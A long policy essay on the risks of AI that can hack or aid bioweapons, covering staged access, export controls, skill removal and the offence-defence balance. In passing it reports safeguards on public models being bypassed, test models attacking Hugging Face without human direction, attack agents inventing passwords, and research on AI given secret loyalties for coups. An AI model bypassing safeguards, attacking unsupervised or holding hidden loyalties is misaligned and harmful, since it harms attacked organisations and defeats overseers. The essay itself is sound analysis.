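Maintainers of open-source software were already receiving many poor bug reports written with AI. Several told Anthropic that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. Even a careful report takes work to check. Garrity cites the experience of Daniel Stenberg, who runs the widely used program curl. Of the five flaws Mythos reported in curl, three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability.

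Reporting more slowly gives maintainers time but leaves the flaws open for longer. Garrity found that 18 flaws had been fixed before Anthropic reported them. So people outside the programme were finding some of the same flaws, and attackers may find others.

Anthropic has responded with a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, but the fund consists of credits for using Claude. Claude can suggest repairs, which will save maintainers some work, but the credits don't pay volunteers to spend more time checking those repairs. Buterin sees a wider funding problem, in which donors to free software tend to support projects they can see, such as apps, and overlook the obscure components those apps depend on. A head start for defenders may therefore achieve more if some of the money pays maintainers directly.

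### Defensive tools that teach attack

A model that can find a software flaw so that it can be fixed can also help someone exploit it. Releasing the fix can reveal the flaw too, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the program, work out what was wrong, and attack people who have not yet updated. Finding flaws faster can therefore hurt defenders who are slow to update, even though it helps those who update quickly.

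Vetting reduces the first danger, but it gets harder as access widens. Suppose each approved organisation has a 0.1% chance per year of letting an attacker use its access. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 18% with 200 organisations and over 99% with 5,000. Anthropic can cut off an account when it notices misuse. It has also decided to offer repairs without direct access to the model, which reduces the risk further and suits the small organisations that are hardest to vet. But specialists who test a network by attacking it still need the model itself.

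### A buffer that may be too short

Toner does not claim that adaptation will succeed. Several threats might arrive at once, or the necessary changes might take too long. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders no time to adapt.

In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies might release them without adequate safeguards. Between May and November, maintainers fixed about three of the reported open-source flaws per day. At that rate, they would need almost four years to fix the 4,458 left in November, even if nobody reported any more.

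Even if defenders can't fix every software flaw during a head start, they can begin with the ones that would do the most harm and use AI to write more of the repairs. They can also adopt protections that don't depend on knowing about each flaw, such as requiring a second proof of identity at login or rewriting old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. Anthropic hopes that developers will eventually use AI to catch most flaws before they release a program, which could give defenders a lasting advantage. That would help with new software, but a power station may keep running its old programs for many years. Defenders may need a longer head start in biology, because they need factories and supplies as well as better designs.

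As a last resort, Buterin proposes giving defenders more time by restricting computing power. Chipmakers would build industrial AI chips that run only with weekly approval from three international bodies, at least one of which has no military ties. If warning signs appeared, the bodies could withhold approval and cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Each approval would cover every chip at once, so no government could exempt its own army. Buterin regards this as temporary because he thinks a laptop will probably be able to do in about five years what a supercomputer can do today.

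## The argument for keeping the most capable AI out of general reach

Staged access assumes that everyone will eventually get each new capability. Some people think a few capabilities are too dangerous for that, however long defenders have to prepare. An extra year of preparation may not help much against an engineered virus that spreads faster than factories can make a vaccine. These people would let the public use almost everything AI can do, and reserve a small set of skills for vetted users.

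Supporters of restricting the most capable AI can argue that a government can later lift a restriction that proves unnecessary, but nobody can recall published weights. They can also cite nuclear weapons as a precedent, since no terrorist group has ever built one.

### Chips, weights and access

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applies that precedent to AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Part of their strategy concerns rivalry between great powers, and another part, on nonproliferation, aims to keep terrorists and criminals from getting AI that can work as an expert hacker or virologist.

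Some advocates of restricting access want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, because both are expensive, hard to make and possible to count. Governments would license sales, track who holds the chips and check that they stay where their owners say they are. Chips could also have built-in features that confirm their location or stop them working for an unauthorised owner.

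Developers would protect model weights from hackers and their own staff. They would also train models to refuse dangerous requests, and check the identity of scientists who need help with hazardous biology. Hendrycks and colleagues do not oppose all open-weight models, but they would forbid the release of one with an expert virologist's skills. They accept that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution.

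In the earlier arithmetic, the yearly risk rises with N, the number of actors capable of a catastrophic attack. If 100,000 people could use either a published model or a public service whose safeguards they can bypass, closing one route leaves N at 100,000. All the measures therefore have to work well enough that attackers can't switch from one route to another.

| Measure | Whom it could stop | What it would have to achieve |
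|---|---|---|
| Tracking chips | Groups that want to train a model or run a large one | Detect even small diversions, and keep doing so as the same skill needs fewer chips |
| Securing weights | Thieves, and everyone they might share a copy with | Prevent every theft, since one published copy is enough |
| Safeguards on a service | Its ordinary users | Hold against people who try many phrasings and accounts |
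| No open-weight release | Everyone who would download the model | Bind every developer able to build one |
| Removing skills before release | People who download the model but can't retrain it | Survive further training and leave useful skills intact |

The comparison with uranium fits training a model much better than using one. Every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium, but once a developer has trained a model, other people can run copies of it on far fewer chips. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). If each parameter takes half a byte, the weights would fill about ten chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. Inspectors might have to notice thousands of missing chips to stop a group from training a frontier model, but they would have to notice about ten to stop it from running a copy of Kimi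 K3.

### Preventive policing

Bostrom's answer, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, addresses a world where these controls have failed or could never have worked, because anyone can make the weapon from common materials. The police would then have to stop people in the act. He imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag", a necklace with cameras and microphones. AI would interpret the recordings live and alert human officers if somebody seemed to be building a weapon. Bostrom calculates that monitoring the whole world this way would cost a government about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of global output.

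Preventive policing would leave N, the number of capable people, unchanged but reduce the chance that an attempt succeeds. If police stopped 99% of attempts by 100,000 capable people, the risk would be the same as with 1,000 capable people and no police. Every country would need this policing, because an attacker could move to one that didn't watch its citizens. Bostrom therefore pairs preventive policing with global governance strong enough to make unwilling states comply.

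He describes the tags as an extreme possibility and does not call for introducing them now. He also recognises that such a system could make a lasting global tyranny more likely. Still, the example shows how much a permanent ban might require once a weapon is cheap to build. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for far less, but they don't expect their controls to last.

### The American controls of June 2026

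In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first US export controls on model weights. The rule covered the most advanced closed models, defined by the amount of computing used to train them. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main requirements took effect.

On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person could have access to Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public with extra safeguards. A government partner, which *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) identifies as Amazon, had found a way round those safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique was simple and that similar ones worked on other companies' public models.

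The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. On 26 June, the department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls entirely on 30 June, after 18 days.

According to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks in the models, report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases. The models no longer need an export licence, but the law behind the export-control order is still in force. Woodward and Rogoyski report that a June executive order set up a standing process for government review of frontier models before release. The government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first. OpenAI's chief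 executive, Sam Altman, accepted the need for safety testing but said, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

The order was a poor way to keep dangerous skills from small groups. It restricted access by nationality, so a French hospital needed a licence that an American extremist did not. Attackers could also have switched to other public models, if Anthropic was right that those had the same weakness. The order did show that a government can remove a closed model worldwide within days.

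### China's draft ban

On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The draft would ban the export of 6 and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rules. One of the bans would cover AI technology that writes malicious code, or alters the code to escape detection, if the technology meets certain thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Tools that use AI to find software flaws would face a licence requirement rather than a ban, because defenders use them too.

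Exporters would also need a licence for the weights and other core technology of a large model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- it ranks among the world's top ten on one of several measures, such as overall performance or amount of use

ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, but four had passed the second.

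The ministries took comments until 15 November, and no final version appears to have followed by December 2026, so the bans and licences are still proposals. Exporters have had to register relevant exports since 16 October, but Akin says the scope of that duty is unsettled.

In Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, a ministry spokesperson gave the risk from "non-state actors" as one reason for the proposal. But the proposal regulates exports, so it wouldn't stop a group inside China from using a Chinese model. It also exempts technology that is already public and promises automatic licences for open-source development. ChinaTalk points out that companies have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. The proposal could therefore speed up the spread of dangerous skills for a few months.

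### Removing dangerous skills before release

Several Chinese developers became more cautious without waiting for the final rules. In November 2026, the journalists Ding and Anderson reported that Tencent had reduced the hacking abilities of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Alibaba released its latest Qwen model without the weights, although earlier Qwen models are among the most downloaded in the world.

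The draft rules were probably not the only cause. Z.ai had already reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the model's weights in August. In October, the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Alibaba may also have had a commercial motive, since a company that keeps a model's weights private can charge for access to it.

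Removing dangerous skills from a model is an appealing policy because the public still gets an open model and nobody has to monitor how people use it. Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving material on cyberattacks out of training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness". He added that no current method removes the risk completely.

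A dangerous skill is harder to remove from a model when it is closely tied to useful ones. Programming doesn't require knowledge of how to grow a virus, so a developer can leave much of virology out of a model's training with little effect on most users. Hacking is harder to separate, because working out why a program fails takes many of the same skills as attacking it. An attacker can also collect public material on hacking and train the model further on it. That takes some skill and money, so removal probably does more to stop beginners than organised groups.

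### Whether controls hurt defenders more

Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security company Aisle, sets out both sides in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* She thinks the best argument for restriction is that a capable model could give years of accumulated knowledge to many people who, unlike elite government hackers, are not yet expert attackers. Restrictions can slow this down and make attacks more expensive, even if they don't stop the most determined groups.

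Baloo nevertheless thinks restrictions hurt defenders more. Defenders need the same skills to find flaws, judge how serious they are and respond to an attack. They are short of staff and have to follow purchasing rules, while criminals can use whatever works. Large companies can hire people to make up for a missing tool, but small firms and public bodies often can't afford to. The Hugging Face team had this problem when closed models refused to analyse its attack logs.

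She compares the restrictions to the "Crypto Wars" of the 1990s, when the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and limited its export. In her view, those limits "primarily delayed defenders". Woodward and Rogoyski also think they failed. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the software freely, and the government had dropped most of the limits by 2000.

Encryption is an imperfect precedent, though. One programmer could write a strong encryption program on an ordinary computer, while only a few companies can train a frontier model. Encryption also mainly protects its user, so the government was restricting a defensive tool. The comparison becomes much closer once a developer publishes a model's weights.

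Baloo's objection is also stronger for software than for biology. Almost every organisation has computers to defend, so a ban on hacking skills would deprive most of them of a useful tool. But a hospital can treat patients and improve its ventilation without knowing how to make a virus more contagious. Only a few vaccine designers and other specialists need that knowledge, and a government could plausibly vet them.

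### One developer is enough

Restrictions on one company do little if another publishes an equally capable model. Suppose ten developers could each build a model with a dangerous skill, and each has a 95% chance per year of keeping it from the public. The chance that all ten do so is 60% over one year and 21% over three. A developer might release such a model for profit, because it disagrees with the policy, or because it fails to notice what the model can do.

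Drew Dennison of the security company Semgrep said that no open-weight model was then close to Mythos at turning software flaws into working attacks. Restricting access to Mythos could therefore still keep that level of ability out of general reach, though for how long depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Dennison also told SC Media that "gating the frontier doesn't touch what's already sitting on a GPU somewhere", referring to the type of chip that runs most AI models.

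Restrictions can also encourage people to look for other suppliers. The Japanese company Sakana AI advertises its Fugu Ultra system as free from the risk of export controls, because it can switch to another model when a government restricts one. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States controlled GPS and could deny it to others, so Europe, Russia and China each spent heavily on their own systems. A government that cuts off its allies may then have to persuade more developers to limit access.

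Supporters can reply that delaying broad access is worthwhile even if the restriction eventually fails. If broad access would create a yearly hazard of 1%, and restriction keeps it at 0.01%, a five-year delay avoids about 5 percentage points of risk. But the hazard returns to 1% when the restriction fails, unless defenders have used the time to lower it. A temporary restriction therefore can't pass the test of stability by itself, and in practice it is worth the same as a longer adaptation buffer.

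A lasting restriction would require at least the United States and China to restrict their own developers. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* reports that the two governments were working on a system to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents. The system could help them respond to an attack, but it doesn't commit either government to keeping any model private.

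### Many weak holders or a few strong ones

Keeping AI from small groups leaves it with governments and large companies, which may abuse it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, seize control of a country. Past coup leaders needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and a coup could fail if enough of them refused. AI that could do their work would remove the need for their cooperation.

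Davidson and colleagues identify three dangers. Leaders could build an AI workforce that is openly loyal to them. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that persists when other institutions use them. And a small group could have exclusive access to the abilities most useful in a coup, such as hacking, planning and weapons design. Restricting access makes the third danger more likely, because fewer people can notice a plot or resist it with comparable tools.

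In June 2026, a single government department gave a mild example of concentrated control when it cut off users in allied countries without notice or published criteria. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Nobody was attempting a coup, but a government willing to abuse the same power could deny AI to its opponents and keep it for its supporters.

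Broad access offers only partial protection against coups. *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that once capable hacking models spread, a smaller group could disrupt important infrastructure at a critical moment. Such a group might help bring down a government even if it could never run the country.

A toy calculation shows how the two dangers might trade off. Suppose a sole holder of a capability has a 2% chance per year of using it to seize power, and that this chance is divided by the number of independent holders, because they can check one another. Suppose also that each holder has a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a catastrophe through misuse.

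| Independent holders | Yearly chance of a seizure of power | Yearly chance of catastrophic misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.0001% | 2% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0.001% | 0.2% |
| 100 | 0.02% | 0.01% | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 0.002% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.0002% | 1% | 1% |

With these invented numbers, having very few or very many holders is much more dangerous than having a number in between. If misuse were a thousand times less likely, 10,000 holders would be safer than 100. The best number therefore depends on the capability, and it is probably much smaller for designing viruses than for finding software flaws.

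The holders also have to be independent. If 100 organisations all use one company's service, that company or its government can cut them off. Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers share powerful capabilities with several institutions, allow outside audits for secret loyalties, and set rules that stop AI systems from helping with a coup. Developers could do all of this and still keep virus design away from the general public.

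A few powerful holders of AI are easier to inspect than thousands of strangers, but the most powerful of them may be the government that appoints the inspectors. An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people before anyone knew who had started it, whereas people who seize power have to keep it, which gives others some time to resist. But a ruler with obedient AI police might be almost impossible to remove.

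This choice gets harder over time. As Toner argued, a government trying to restrict a capability has to watch more people as the capability gets cheaper, and whoever does the watching gains enormous power. Keeping the capability from many weak actors could therefore require the concentration of power that Davidson and colleagues fear.

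## Software: whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI

If defenders gain more than attackers from AI that finds flaws in software, broad access makes computers safer, as Kapoor and Narayanan expect. If attackers gain more at first but defenders can catch up, it makes sense to give defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. A lasting restriction on hacking skills makes sense only if attackers would keep the advantage.

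The other two positions depend less on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI in software. Herd's attacker builds secret factories and does most of the work outside other people's networks. The argument about rare attackers applies only to weapons that could devastate civilisation, and no cyberattack has come close to doing that.

### Finding flaws and fixing them

The earlier example of a program with 100 flaws uses a formula by Garfinkel and Dafoe. Suppose a program has N flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D. If they search independently, the number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses is, on average,

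A × (N − D) / N

If N is 100 and each side finds a share x of the flaws, this becomes 100x(1 − x), so the danger rises and then falls as x grows, as in the earlier pattern.

A small group can be dangerous even if it searches far less than the defender. If a piece of software has 100 flaws, and the defender finds 90 while the group finds 10, the group has about a two in three chance of finding at least one that the defender missed. If the defender finds 99, the chance falls to 10%.

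The formula assumes that defenders fix every flaw they find. Suppose instead that they leave a share u of those flaws unpatched. The attacker can use any of these that it also finds, so the total number of usable flaws becomes

100x(1 − x) + 100ux²

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if defenders patch all they find | Usable flaws if they leave 20% unpatched | Usable flaws if they leave 60% unpatched |
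|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 30 | 40 |
| 90% | 9 | 25 | 58 |
| 99% | about 1 | 21 | 60 |

If defenders leave 20% of the flaws they find unpatched, the danger still peaks and then falls, but it never falls below 20 once the tools are good. If they leave more than half unpatched, the danger doesn't fall at all, and every improvement in the tools helps attackers. Much of the dispute about AI and software is therefore about patching. By November 2026, Anthropic knew of fixes for only 12% of the open-source flaws it had reported, though maintainers had had little time to deal with many of them.

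Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that the two sides find flaws independently. That is less likely if both use the same AI model, which will tend to lead them to the same flaws. Suppose each side finds 50 of the 100 flaws. If they search independently, the attacker has 25 that the defender missed. If the defender finds 80% of whatever the attacker finds, the attacker has only 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that such overlap favours defenders, which supports giving everyone similar models. The overlap helps only if the defender fixes the shared flaws before the attacker uses them.

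Their model also leaves out new flaws, although programmers add some every day. Suppose they add 10 a month to a large system, and defenders remove 20% of its flaws each month. The number left after each month's repairs settles at 40. If AI lets programmers write twice as much code of the same quality, the number rises to 80. If AI also lets defenders remove 40% a month, the number falls to 30. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect defence to win decisively if defenders' tools can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

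### DARPA's test of automatic repair

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a two-year competition to see whether AI could find and repair software flaws without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the final in August 2025, in which systems built by seven teams ran by themselves for about 143 hours. Each team had $85,000 for cloud computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs, including curl and Wireshark. They based most of these on old flaws but wrote them afresh, so that the models could not have seen them in training. A successful patch earned three times as many points as proof that a flaw existed, and teams earned more for working quickly.

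In the final, the systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first announced 77% and 61%, but corrected these figures after finding it had miscounted the planted flaws. In the semifinal a year earlier, the systems had found 37% and patched 25%. In the final, they took an average of 45 minutes to submit a patch and spent about $152 per task.

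The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of the 12 in programs written in Java but none of the 6 in programs written in C, CyberScoop reports. C matters because much of the world's basic software is written in it.

The results show that AI can write many repairs cheaply, but a single defender would probably do worse, because the 86% combines the discoveries of seven systems. The organisers also gave the teams ready-made test programs that fed inputs into the software, and they did not score five projects that lacked them. Even under these conditions, the systems failed to patch 11 of the 54 flaws they found, or about 20%.

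The 2025 competition also did not measure whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, because nobody was attacking. In an earlier DARPA contest that ended in 2016, teams' systems attacked one another's programs as well as defending their own. The 2025 teams did not have to persuade a hospital or a power company to install their patches either.

Trail of Bits, which came second, avoided the most advanced models because it believed cheaper ones would be enough if engineers broke the work into small, well-defined tasks. If that is right, small organisations may be able to defend themselves without access to the most advanced models, and attackers may also be able to do more with ordinary ones. DARPA said all seven teams would release their systems as open-source software, which attackers can also download.

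### Eighteen differences between attack and defence

In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) considered more than the search for flaws. He collected nine arguments that defenders have a natural advantage in cyber conflict and nine that attackers do, then asked how AI might affect each one. The table lists seven of these 18 arguments.

| Difference | Who benefits | What AI could change |
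|---|---|---|
| Defenders choose how to set up their networks | Defenders | Small organisations could protect theirs as well as large companies do |
| Defenders can run large models openly, while an intruder has to avoid notice | Defenders | Defenders could often use the stronger model during an attack |
| An attack usually has to get past several defences | Defenders | Defenders could run and monitor more defences |
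| An attacker needs only one success | Attackers | Attackers could try many more times |
| Attackers choose whom to attack | Attackers | There could be fewer weak targets, or more software to attack |
| Defenders have to keep their systems running | Attackers | Organisations could test updates faster and install them sooner |
| Defenders need more approvals before they act | Attackers | Attackers would gain more from speed unless defenders simplified their rules |

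If AI lets attackers try ten times as often, defenders have to make each attempt ten times less likely to succeed to keep the number of break-ins the same. Having several layers of defence may make this easier. Suppose an intruder has to get past four independent defences, and each stops half of the attempts that reach it. About 6% of attempts succeed. If AI helps each defence stop 80%, only 0.16% succeed, which more than makes up for the tenfold increase in attempts. But defences are not always independent, and a single flaw can bypass several of them. In 2014, a flaw called Heartbleed let attackers read private information directly from web servers.

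Lohn thinks writing patches has rarely been the main difficulty for defenders. Installing them takes much longer, because an update can interrupt work or break something else. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted businesses around the world. After a failure like this, a hospital has good reason to test updates before installing them. Lohn therefore expects AI that tests updates to help defenders more than AI that writes them faster.

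Defenders can also limit the damage an attack could do by keeping backups and manual controls, or by not connecting a dangerous system to the internet. AI could weaken these protections. If a factory replaces its control panels and operators with AI agents, its staff may be unable to take over when somebody hacks the agents. Lohn adds that the agents may be easier to trick than ordinary software.

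He concludes that no single answer covers all of cyber conflict. A summary from CSET, the Georgetown University research centre where he works, is cautiously hopeful. Defenders could gain more than attackers if AI reliably does the routine work that overwhelms them and they keep up with newly discovered flaws, but this is "far from guaranteed".

### Whether AI can deceive defenders

Lennart Maschmeyer, a political scientist at Georgia Tech, is more confident that defenders will gain more. *The AI Revolution in Cyber Conflict* (Maschmeyer, 2026) summarises an argument he made in the journal *International Security*. Attackers have to deceive people and computers to get in and stay hidden, while defenders have to detect them. He thinks today's AI models are very good at detection and poor at deception, because they mostly reproduce patterns from their training data.

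He argues that AI makes hackers more efficient, since they can attack more targets with less work, but not necessarily more effective. By effective he means able to break into a particular target without being caught and achieve what they want there. He expects this difference to matter most against large, rich organisations, which have plenty of data for their defensive AI to analyse.

Maschmeyer tests this on two attacks that used Anthropic's model Claude. In 2025, hackers working for the Chinese government chose about 30 targets and had AI agents do 80% to 90% of the work. They broke into only a few of the targets, and the agents sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret. In February 2026, a small group of activists needed over 1,000 prompts to Claude and ChatGPT to steal more than 150 gigabytes of data from the Mexican government. A month earlier, another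 group had stolen more than 15 times as much from the same government without AI.

These cases fit Maschmeyer's argument, but the flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found, and the previously unknown flaw that OpenAI's models used to reach Hugging Face, count against part of it. Frontier AI can evidently do more than repeat known attacks. On the other hand, Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, as Maschmeyer would expect.

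Efficiency may also be enough for some attackers. A method that works 1% of the time will almost certainly fail against one well-guarded ministry, but a group willing to extort money from anyone can use it on 10,000 companies and expect about 100 victims. Lohn similarly argues that attackers who just want to cause havoc have a better chance of getting into at least one target if they can go after a town's police station, fire department, dam and power grid at the same time.

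Maschmeyer agrees that AI helps weak attackers most. He expects it to greatly increase cybercrime against organisations that can't afford good defences, even as cyber conflict between states becomes less intense. His argument also depends on three conditions: both sides must adopt AI, defenders must patch the flaws it finds, and current AI designs must not give way to one that is better at deception. His argument is therefore only partly reassuring about small groups. He doubts that AI will give them the power of a state, but they will find it easier to rob poorly defended organisations such as clinics.

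### Organisations that nobody bothered to attack

Murphy and Stone think many of the organisations they call trailing-edge have got by because attacking them was not worth the effort. For example, a criminal has little reason to break into a clinic if doing so earns $3,000 on average but takes $5,000 worth of skilled work. If AI reduces that cost to $500, the clinic becomes worth attacking, even though its computers have not changed.

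Murphy and Stone expect AI to make such attacks cheaper by letting one person supervise more of them at once and letting people with little training carry them out. They also expect AI to hide some of the clues that investigators use to identify hackers, such as their working hours and favourite tools, so fewer criminals will fear arrest. A clinic might respond by spending more on security, but it will have to compete with every other new victim for scarce specialists.

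The American credit agency Equifax shows how hard basic security work can be even for a large company. In March 2017 the US government warned Equifax about a serious flaw in a program it used. Its staff patched the copies they knew about but missed one in an old part of the network. Attackers got in through that copy in May, and Equifax didn't notice until the end of July. The attackers stole records on about 148 million Americans. An earlier audit had told the company to keep a proper inventory of its software and automate its patching, but it had not done so.

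AI could have helped here. Murphy and Stone expect models to become good at finding forgotten machines and working out which new flaws affect them. In the long run, they also expect AI to reduce the number of flaws per line of new code and give defenders a decisive advantage in spotting intruders. But every company's network is different, so adapting these tools to each one can take months or years. Companies also rely mostly on code that is already written, and when Murphy and Stone published in 2025, AI was still much worse at reworking old code than at writing new code.

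Some organisations can't install a fix because nobody has made one for them. After programmers fixed the Heartbleed flaw, owners of industrial control systems and other specialised equipment had to wait for the manufacturers to build the fix into their products. This took weeks, and it never happened if the manufacturer had gone out of business. A model that finds every flaw would not solve that problem, and the owner would still have to replace or disconnect the equipment.

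AI also gives slow organisations less time to install a patch before attackers work out the flaw from it. While building a test of AI hacking skills, one of the two authors used Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, to attack known flaws, working from public descriptions and records of changes to the programs. He succeeded with several serious flaws within hours. Many attackers used to wait for a researcher to publish a working example of an attack. If AI removes that wait, an organisation that takes a month to install updates is exposed for most of that month.

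### Attacks with freely available tools

In October 2026, several security companies described attacks using ARTEX, an open-source program that connects a language model to hacking tools and divides the work among several AI agents. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports the largest of these, which CrowdStrike linked to DeepSeek's model. A spying group connected to China, which CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries in 11 days. The targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies and American defence and semiconductor companies.

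CrowdStrike confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations after breaking in. According to The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026), the company estimated that they had got into about 140 of the 200, with only moderate confidence in some cases. If the larger figure is right, their success rate was far higher than that of the hackers of 2025, who broke into only a few of about 30 targets. The agents mostly used familiar methods, and at one Greek government body they relied on digital keys from 2022 that the staff had apparently never changed.

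Vapor Panda appears to work for a state, so earlier attacks on South Korean financial companies are better evidence of what small actors can do. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably carried out those attacks with the same program, ARTEX, according to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*. Google's security researchers have also seen criminal extortion groups use ARTEX since late August. Its developer withdrew the code in October because people were misusing it, but copies still circulate.

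The program works with models from several companies, so no single AI company could stop these attacks by closing an account. It may also be cheap to run. In one of Vapor Panda's break-ins, the planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model processes. At 30 cents per million tokens, for example, that would cost $420, which a criminal could afford if they expected to steal more than that.

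The South Korean case shows that one person can run such attacks, but it doesn't show that the person was a beginner. In the Vapor Panda campaign, people still chose the targets and gave instructions. Help Net Security describes another campaign in which Chinese-speaking hackers broke into schools or universities in Africa and Latin America by hand, then waited two weeks before installing an AI agent. The agent helped them take over administrators' accounts within four days. A Google researcher told iTnews there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking. OpenAI's test models had attacked Hugging Face without a human directing them, but no criminal group is known to have run an attack this way.

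One operator can clearly attempt more than before. CrowdStrike told reporters that a person typing commands by hand manages up to 40 an hour, while ARTEX can exceed 1,500. The company expects such tools to allow "small teams to quickly scale intrusions across many targets simultaneously", as quoted in National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed*.

### Whether the damage has grown

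CrowdStrike saw 89% more activity from AI-using attackers in 2025 than in 2024, according to Express Computer's *2026 CrowdStrike Global Threat Report* (2026). Criminals also took only 29 minutes on average to move from the first computer they broke into to another. CrowdStrike counted about 45 attacks by AI agents in September 2026 and 126 in most of October, The Vanguard USA reports.

These figures measure activity and speed, and they come from a company that sells protection against such attacks. Some of the increase may come from ordinary hackers adopting AI. If a criminal attacked 20 companies last year without AI and 20 this year with it, the count of AI-aided attacks rises by 20 but the total number of attacks stays the same. Even if total attempts rose by 89%, successful attacks would fall slightly if defenders halved the success rate.

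Cyberattacks caused serious harm even without today's AI. According to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, two attacks in 2017, North Korea's WannaCry and Russia's NotPetya, together caused more than $10 billion in economic harm within about six weeks. The essay also cites an estimate that ransomware attacks on American hospitals led to the deaths of 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. None of the AI-aided attacks described above has caused known harm on the scale of the 2017 attacks, although the harm from stolen government secrets may take years to appear.

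The essay gives three reasons why cyberattacks have done serious harm without causing a global catastrophe:

- Societies rarely let human safety depend entirely on computers.
- Only a few highly capable groups, mostly states, have had the most destructive tools, and they fear retaliation.
- Defenders can use the same advances in technology as attackers.

An accident in August 2023 illustrates the first reason. Britain's air traffic control system failed, and airlines had to cancel or divert many flights. Every plane in the air landed safely because pilots could fly manually and reach controllers through backup communications. A hacker who caused the same failure would have caused the same disruption but probably killed nobody.

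The essay's author expects defenders to keep up if they continue to invest, and worries most that destructive tools will spread to more groups. Terrorists with no interest in their own survival have long wanted such tools and failed to get them. A state that could black out an American city has to consider how the United States would respond, but these groups may not care.

Even with better tools, a small group that wanted to cause a catastrophe would need to damage many important systems at once, or keep them from recovering. The WannaCry worm suggests how a group might reach that many systems. Murphy and Stone describe how it spread by itself to hundreds of thousands of computers through one flaw in Microsoft Windows, two months after Microsoft had released the fix. The attackers collected only about $250,000 in ransom but caused over $4 billion in losses.

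Lohn thinks AI could make shared flaws of this kind more common. If a few models write most of the world's software, they may repeat the same mistake in programs from thousands of companies. As a remedy, he suggests instructing the models to vary how they write code.

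## Biology: whether defences can keep up with attackers who use AI

Programmers who fix a flaw in software can send the fix to a billion computers at almost no cost. In biology, the attacker has this advantage in distribution, because a contagious pathogen copies itself inside its victims, while defenders have to manufacture every dose of vaccine and deliver it to a person. Even people who expect defenders to win in software often call biology the hardest case.

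Suppose 100 people have caught a new virus by the time doctors notice it, and that number doubles every week. After 10 weeks about 100,000 people have caught it, and after 20 weeks about 100 million. Even the first COVID-19 vaccines, which were developed very quickly, took about 11 months to go from a published genetic sequence to approval for general use.

The costs of attack and defence are just as lopsided. If it took $10 billion of vaccines, masks and monitoring to cancel a $1 million attack, Garfinkel and Dafoe's ratio R would be 10,000. At that level, a small group can defeat a rich society.

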